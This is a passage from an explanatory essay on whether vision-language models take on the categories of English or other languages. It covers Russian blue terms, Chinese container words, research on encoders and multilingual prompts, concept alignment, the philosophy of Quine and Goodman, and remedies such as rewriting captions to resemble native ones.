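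A smaller experiment swapped the names of whole categories. For example, pictures of school supplies were given the names of birds, so the pictures within each group still resembled one another. The model scored 51.5 on the broader categories, compared with 57.5 with the correct names and 34.7 for always giving the more common answer. The difference between 57.5 and 51.5 was not statistically significant. So the language model could apply the category "bird" to things that look nothing like birds, as long as they formed a visually consistent group.

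All these tests were in English, but they suggest how a model could use Chinese categories even if its encoder had never learned from Chinese captions. If the language model had learned from text that *ping* (瓶) covers many bottles and jars, it could group them under that word even if it had learned only their separate names in training with pictures. Dividing a category, as Russian does with blue, may be harder, because the encoder and connector must have preserved the relevant differences.

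Xu and colleagues suggest teaching a model specific names in one language and testing it on broader categories in another. Using categories that differ between the two languages, such as those for containers, could show directly whether the language model supplies each language's grouping. They also tried to test spatial relations, but their models couldn't learn the basic task well enough.

### Can a question change how a model represents a picture?

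The language model processes the encoder's output through many further layers, and a question placed before the picture can influence this processing. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, using simple pictures of coloured shapes.

For each colour and shape, Song and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal states that indicated its presence. They then compared the states for the same pictures after different instructions. Telling the model to focus on shape or colour strengthened the information about that property of each object.

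Questions also left a kind of marker on the relevant objects. When the researchers asked what was to the left of a green square, they could identify the relevant object from the internal representations of the picture. Descriptions of the same objects without a question left no such marker. In Qwen2.5-VL, adding the marker to a different object, and removing it from the original one where necessary, changed the answer in about 60% of cases for counting and nearly always for the other tasks.

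These changes resemble Lupyan's label feedback, in which words temporarily affect how people process what they see. A question containing *goluboy* might similarly strengthen the difference between light and dark blue while a model answers in Russian. But Song and colleagues used only English prompts and clearly different colours, such as red and blue. Their experiments show that wording can change a picture's representation after the encoder, but they did not test whether changing the language would move a category boundary.

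In *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave InternVL3.5-14B the same pictures with equivalent prompts in ten languages, including Italian, Japanese and Korean. They recorded how much weight the model gave to each part of the picture just before it began to answer. The patterns were almost the same in every language, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95.

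Zheng and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis to compare the model's internal states for 4,146 images paired with descriptions in different languages. Average agreement between languages was 0.76, and 0.77 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so the models organised the examples in broadly similar ways whatever the language. But the descriptions were translations of the same English texts, and an average over thousands of varied pictures can again hide a difference at a single category boundary.

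Another of their tests suggests that models represent an answer's language partly separately from its content. The researchers shifted InternVL3.5's internal states very slightly towards the English average, which made it answer every Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese prompt in English. The answers still mentioned about 54% of the objects that annotators had listed for the pictures. If a model can switch languages this easily while describing much the same things, it may often keep its categories and change only the words.

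The separation isn't complete. When the researchers tried to restore the original language by shifting the states back in later layers, the model mentioned only about 8% of the objects. Differences between languages also grew as the model wrote longer answers, because each new word depended on the words before it. This drift would have little effect on a test that asks only for the name of a colour, but researchers who compare long descriptions could mistake it for a difference in categories.

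Later training can also change the encoder itself. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) studied objects with a typical colour, such as bananas. They found that simple classifiers could identify this colour from an encoder's features even when the picture was grey. In complete vision-language models, training after the encoder was joined to the language model could greatly affect how easily the classifiers recovered colour from the encoder.

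Text that an encoder meets after its original captions may therefore also influence it. If engineers update the encoder while they train a model to answer questions in Russian, the Russian answers could change how the encoder represents blue. Ananthram and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same encoder in every version. For InternVL, copies of the same encoder could diverge when trained with language models of different sizes. Before attributing the differences in colour naming entirely to the language models, researchers should check that the finished encoders still represent the colours the same way.

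## Whose ontology do aligned models inherit?

No single language supplies the categories of the models people use. English captions influence them, as do filters, label lists, translation software, a language model's training text and the people who rate its answers. Researchers have shown that several of these change what a model describes or how it groups pictures. Nobody appears to have traced one language's category boundary from captions to the behaviour of a finished model.

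A model's ontology is the range of things, properties and relations it can distinguish and refer to. Whether it matters that this ontology resembles one language's categories more than another's depends partly on what people mean by "aligned".

### Two meanings of "aligned"

Engineers call image and text embeddings aligned when each picture's embedding lies close to its caption's. In AI safety, an aligned model is one that follows human intentions and values. A model can be aligned in either sense without the other. CLIP can match a photograph of a knife to the word "knife" without being taught what a robot should do with one, and a chatbot that cannot process images can still follow instructions.

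Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that a machine can't work out what people want unless it knows which concepts they are using. For example, someone who doesn't know what a bike lane is may stand in one while waiting to cross the road. An observer who assumes that everyone knows about bike lanes might conclude that this person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

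The usual way to infer people's goals from their actions is inverse reinforcement learning. An observer watches a route, *ζ*, and estimates the rewards, *R*, that would make it a sensible choice, assuming that the person knows how the world works. Rane and colleagues also estimate the person's own simplified picture of the world, *T̃*:

*P*(*R*, *T̃* | *ζ*) ∝ *P*(*ζ* | *R*, *T̃*) *P*(*R*, *T̃*)

The test used simulated walkers in three mazes. Some walkers knew that they could pass through light blue squares in the walls, while others treated every wall as solid. One walker preferred a pink goal but didn't know about the squares, so it reached that goal in only one maze and settled for a yellow goal in the other two. The usual method inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow. The method that also estimated how the walker represented the maze correctly inferred pink. When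 100 people judged the same routes, their answers were much closer to those of the second method.

Something similar could happen with colours. Suppose a Russian speaker gives away every *siniy* (dark blue) coat and keeps every *goluboy* (light blue) one. A model that barely distinguishes the shades would treat both groups as blue, so it might infer that the person doesn't care about colour and dislikes long coats.

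Caption language would cause this mistake only if training on English captions left the two shades so close together that the rest of the model could not easily separate them, the person's wishes depended on the difference, and neither later training nor the person's own corrections fixed the problem. The first condition is doubtful, because light and dark blue differ so much as pixels and English captions sometimes mark the difference. The last is doubtful too, at least for a model that people can correct. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, describes value alignment as a repeated, two-way process that needs monitoring throughout a system's life.

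The maze experiment doesn't test any of these conditions. Its walkers either knew about the gaps or didn't, and language played no part. The experiment shows that a difference in concepts can lead to a mistake about values, but not that differences between languages are large enough to cause one.

In a later paper, *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) warn that people and models can share a word without sharing its meaning. One image classifier, for example, had learned to label pictures with snow in the background "wolf". The researchers also think people have an advantage over machines because people already have so much in common. Two people can talk about apples even if one thinks of a red apple and the other of a green one. The container experiments support this, since speakers of three languages sorted the objects similarly despite naming them differently. A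 model that grouped the objects as these speakers did could probably work with any of the three vocabularies, as long as it used the right one for each speaker.

### Who chooses the categories?

The table covers the stages of building a vision-language model, from its captions to its final training. It separates what experiments have found from what would also have to be true for one language's categories to last from the captions to the final model.

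| Stage | Who or what chooses | What experiments show | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web captions | People who post pictures | Writers in different languages mention somewhat different things | Their words move an encoder's category boundaries |
| Filtering | An earlier model | Translating captions before filtering changes which pictures remain | Filters remove distinctions that English usually leaves out |
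| Label lists | Designers, often using WordNet | Broad and narrow labels produce different image features | English nouns produce specifically English groupings |
| Translation | Software or human translators | Translations keep the English writer's choice of content | Encoders lose visual distinctions as a result |
| Rewriting | Another model | Rewrites improve matching to native captions | Rewrites pass on the other model's boundaries |
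| Language model's text | Authors of that text | More Chinese text can reduce Western bias | The text changes where a model divides what it sees |
| Final training | Raters and authors of written rules | No direct test of visual categories | Raters and rules narrow the available categories |

Filters let one model's categories influence the next, as when CLIP and a model distilled from it selected the captions for LAION-5B. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that such filters favour English. This shows that filtering affects the mix of languages, but researchers would have to compare the colour words in the accepted and rejected captions to find out whether particular distinctions disappear.

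The evidence on label lists has a similar gap. Buettner and colleagues say that ImageNet's hierarchy of English nouns biases models towards the everyday categories of English speakers. This is plausible, since Ahn and colleagues found that changing the labels changed their networks' features, but all the labels they used were English.

The claim about final training comes from *Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Landay and colleagues, 2025). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, raters compare answers that a model has already written, so they can't choose a way of dividing things up that none of the answers uses. In Constitutional AI, developers write principles and the model revises its own answers to fit them. Haghighi and colleagues doubt that this would widen a model's ontology, because the model revises using the assumptions it already has.

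They did not measure either effect, and raters could also correct a mistaken category. If one of a model's answers called a light blue coat *siniy* and another called it *goluboy*, a Russian-speaking rater who saw the picture would presumably prefer the second. The outcome depends on who the raters are, whether they see the picture and how much the answers vary. Haghighi and colleagues mention DITTO, a method that removes the restriction on options by having people write the answer they want instead of choosing from a list, but they think it is unclear whether a model could learn such subtle differences from the examples.

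Chinese is now a second major source of both text, as in Baichuan 2, and captions, as in the Wukong and Taisu collections, so "English" is also too simple an answer. Several of the open models that researchers now test most often, including Qwen, InternVL and Kimi, come from developers in China. These models may not all have learned to describe pictures mainly from English speakers, although a model developed in China may still have learned from English captions, either directly or through the encoder it started from.

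Adding captions in a second major language would help a model learn some distinctions more than others. Mandarin captions could teach it that *ping* (瓶) covers many bottles and jars. They would do little to teach it the Russian distinction between light and dark blue, because the ordinary Mandarin word for blue, *lan* (蓝), covers both, as "blue" does in English.

### Can one set of categories be correct?

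If nature is already divided into kinds, a language can get the divisions right or wrong. *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery* discusses this idea using Plato's image of carving nature at its joints. According to the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi, many accounts of natural kinds require that science be able to discover them. If scientists find that their categories don't correspond to real divisions, they revise them. The members of a natural kind also share important properties that support predictions about new cases. On this view, people who classify whales as fish make a mistake that biology can correct, and a model that learned from their captions could repeat it.

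Lightness varies continuously, so there is no natural boundary between light and dark blue for either Russian or English speakers to find. People make bottles and jars, and manufacturers help decide what to call them. Someone can therefore believe that there is one correct way to classify the chemical elements without believing the same of colours or containers.

W. V. O. Quine raised a deeper doubt about whether anything fixes what a word refers to. He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. As Rane and colleagues explain, the word might mean "rabbit", a stage in a rabbit's life, or an undetached part of a rabbit. Pointing can't settle which one is meant, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

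Asking "Is this the same rabbit as that?" doesn't settle it either, because the linguist first has to translate the words for "is the same as". The encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman 1908* explains that they could equally mean "is a stage of the same series as". Linguists naturally assume that a short word refers to a whole, lasting object that stands out from its background. In a passage reproduced in *Quine’s indeterminacies* (2013), Quine calls this assumption "a very sensible imposition", but says it comes from the linguist and settles something the facts leave open.

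CLIP faces the same ambiguity as the linguist in Quine's example. Every photograph of a living rabbit also shows parts of a rabbit and a moment in its life, so CLIP could match all the captions correctly whether "rabbit" referred to the animal, its parts, or a moment in its life. The difference between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue) is easier to study because the two words fit different photographs. Researchers can therefore test where a model puts a boundary, but Quine's argument makes it harder to claim that a model with the right boundaries must represent the same meanings that people do.

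Rane and colleagues conclude that people and models need to share a conceptual structure as well as the use of words. Quine's conclusion is more radical, because if there is no fact about which interpretation is right, there is no hidden meaning for the model to match. He still thought some groupings were better than others. In a passage quoted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he suggests that natural selection gave people a sense of similarity that helps them predict events, and that science gradually replaces it with better standards.

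Nelson Goodman made a related point with an invented word, "grue". An emerald is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it by then and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who classifies by "green" expects an emerald first examined after that date to be green, while someone who classifies by "grue" expects it to be blue. The observations fit both words equally well, so people need some other reason to prefer "green".

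In *Ways of Worldmaking*, Goodman (1978) calls categories like green "relevant" kinds instead of "natural" ones, because he wanted a term that could also cover musical works and types of machinery, and because he thought people usually rely on a category out of habit, tradition or some new purpose. He also noted that two descriptions of the world can contain the same categories but give them different importance. English and Russian seem to differ in this way over blue. English speakers can tell light shades from dark ones, but they often treat the difference as irrelevant in ordinary descriptions.

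Goodman thought that many descriptions could be right, even when they conflict. In *Notes on the Well-Made World* (1984), his example is that the earth stands still and also revolves around the sun, depending on the frame of reference. He also thought that some descriptions are wrong, and that even right ones don't suit every purpose. He pointed out that nobody has much use for a category that combines tomatoes, triangles, typewriters, tyrants and tornadoes.

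Nelson Goodman's most controversial claim was that people make worlds by describing them. Scheffler (2010) criticises this claim in *Worlds and versions*. The argument about categories doesn't depend on that claim, because people can accept that there are several good ways to describe one world that nobody made.

Goodman's approach also complicates one of the examples in *Concept Alignment*. Young children often say that a tall, thin glass holds more liquid than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour in the same amount. Rane and colleagues say this is because the children lack the concept of volume. Goodman thought the experimenter should first make clear what is supposed to be the same, since the volume stays constant but the height does not. So some apparent mistakes, by children or by models, may be reasonable answers to a different question.

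These philosophers disagree about whether any categories belong to nature itself, but this matters less when a model has to follow an instruction. If someone asks in Russian for the *siniy* coat, the right coat is the one Russian speakers would call *siniy*. The model needs to know how the speaker divides blue, even if some other division is truer to nature.

### The worry about a monoculture

Ye and colleagues suggest that reliance on English could produce a "perceptual monoculture". They mention it only briefly, but it could happen through shared encoders. Many products use the same few encoders, so if those encoders represent a distinction poorly, all the products may handle it poorly. People who rely on the products may then see fewer descriptions that mention the distinction, and developers may use those descriptions to train the next models.

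Some of Ye and colleagues' results suggest that models still produce a good deal of variety. They compared captions that one model wrote in three languages with English captions from three models. After translation, the single model's captions were almost as varied, with 92% as many different objects, 98% as many relations and 98% as many attributes. But we would also expect this if the three models used for the English captions were very similar to each other.

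In another test, they measured the share of objects people had listed for a picture that appeared in a set of three captions. LLaVA's English captions covered 9.5% of the objects, while a mixture of English, French and Chinese captions covered 12.0%. Three French captions covered 11.6%, so French alone provided most of that gain. Across all the combinations they tried, mixed sets averaged 12.0% and sets in one language about 10%. LLaVA used the same vision encoder throughout, so these differences came from what its language model included in the captions.

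Haghighi and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers who study bias usually ask whether a system treats people fairly, and seldom examine its built-in assumptions about what exists. They asked GPT-4o to draw a tree, then told it they were from Iran, and also asked in Persian. The style changed, but the pictures still showed a single trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. A critic of bias might ask why Iranian trees are missing from the first picture, but Haghighi and colleagues also ask why a tree should be a separate object at all, when its roots connect it to fungi and other trees.

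In one study, researchers put 14 questions to four chatbots: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Bard. Answers from all four included the point that people understand the world in different ways, but the chatbots produced alternatives to their first answers only when asked. Their definitions of a human being started from a biological individual rather than from someone who exists through relationships with others. Their answers listed Western schools of thought separately but often grouped others under labels such as "Indigenous ontologies".

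The researchers asked each question only once and say they did not intend an audit. The chatbots are also several generations old. Some questions were about the chatbots' own assumptions, and the replies may reflect how people write about the subject more than how the models work. The exercise is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence about current models.

Their second example shows that designers can build in categories without using captions. In a simulation called Generative Agents, a language model controls 25 characters, who choose which memories to use based on how recent, relevant and important the memories are. The developers explain that eating breakfast should score low for importance and a break-up should score high. Training the language model on more languages would not remove the rule that memories need an importance score.

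There are good arguments against the fear of a monoculture. Speakers can combine words to express a distinction that no single word makes, and a model can learn that distinction from a phrase such as "light blue".

Speakers of the same language also differ, as Mandarin speakers did when naming the people in photographs. Ye and colleagues warn against "linguistic essentialism", the assumption that everyone who speaks a language describes the world in the same way, and present their results as differences in averages. A model that gave every Russian speaker the same boundary between light and dark blue would still oversimplify how people categorize color.

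A shared set of categories also has practical benefits. It lets a person search in Russian and find pictures captioned only in English, and it lets researchers compare models and pool data from many countries. For a rare language, borrowing the categories of a more common one may be better than having no working model.

Every model has to treat some differences as more important than others. Goodman saw the same problem for people, writing that "a willingness to welcome all worlds builds none." Removing captions would still leave the influence of the photographers, the people who chose the pictures, and the training method, which may discard colour altogether.

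Together, these replies make it unlikely that English captions prevent models from representing other languages' categories. But a common standard still makes more work for some speakers than for others. A Russian speaker who has to add "light" or "dark" to be understood does extra work that an English speaker doesn't. A model that converts every request into its nearest English equivalent may also get the answer wrong without the user learning why. The evidence that encoders converge on broad categories does little to address these problems, because they would arise near the boundaries between categories.

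### Do the proposed remedies work?

Ye and colleagues recommend training on captions written by native speakers rather than translations from English. The best evidence for this is Buettner and Kovashka's experiment, in which native German captions had a small advantage over professional translations. Ye and colleagues also trained a captioning model on an equal mixture of Vertex captions from seven languages, which made it more versatile than single-language models but less suited to any one language. It scored an average of 0.238 across the seven languages, while single-language models averaged 0.259 on their own language and 0.225 on others.

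Because native captions are expensive, Buettner and colleagues rewrote English ones to resemble them. For each training picture, their program found the most similar picture in a reference set of 9,666 that had both English and native captions. It translated the native caption into English and gave it to Llama 3.2, a model that accepts images, alongside the English caption as an example of how to rewrite the training caption. In one case, the translated native caption added a snowboarder's blue clothing, and the model added a red hat to its description of a skier. Translation software then turned the rewritten caption into Japanese or German. During training, mCLIP received a translation of either the original caption or the rewritten one, chosen at random.

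The researchers compared this with two simpler methods that used no native examples. One paraphrased the English caption, and the other rewrote it using the picture. The table gives mean recall on native captions. "Hard cases" are those that a model trained on native captions got right and a model trained on translations got wrong.

| Training captions | Japanese | German | Japanese, hard cases | German, hard cases |
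|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 38.5 | 37.4 | 0 | 0 |
| With paraphrases | 40.2 | 37.6 | 11.4 | 9.2 |
| With rewrites based on the picture | 40.4 | 38.2 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| With rewrites based on native examples | 41.2 | 38.8 | 15.1 | 13.9 |
| Native captions only | 44.7 | 38.8 | 58.9 | 55.0 |

For Japanese, the native examples helped close 44% of the gap between translated and native captions, and combining all three kinds of rewrite raised the score to 42.0, closing 56%. Most of the improvement did not depend on Japanese speakers, since rewrites based only on the picture gained 1.9 points and the native examples added another 0.8. Greater variety in the captions apparently helped more than imitating Japanese descriptions.

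Tests in other languages are consistent with this. Models trained with the Japanese-guided rewrites scored 54.4 on Chinese captions and 44.2 on Czech ones, slightly below the 54.8 and 45.6 scored by models trained with the unguided rewrites. The Japanese examples therefore helped with Japanese but had no special benefit for Chinese, a neighbouring country's language.

The hard cases exaggerate the gains because the researchers chose cases that the model trained on translations got wrong, so it scores zero. A second model trained on the same translations from a different random start would probably get some right by luck. It is fairer to compare the three kinds of rewrite with each other. In that comparison, the native examples have a clear advantage of about three points over rewrites based only on the picture.

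The amount of work the method saves also varies. For Japanese, the reference set was about an eighth the size of the training set of 73,117 pictures, so the method could save a great deal of work. For German, the rewrites equalled the score of native captions but needed native captions for just as many pictures, since both sets contained 9,666.

Even when it works, this remedy mainly changes what captions mention. Both the native example and the rewritten caption pass through English, so a Russian writer's choice between *goluboy* and *siniy* could be lost. To teach a model that distinction, developers would have to keep the Russian words and let them influence the vision encoder. MetaCLIP 2's training comes closest, but its developers did not test where the model divides blue.
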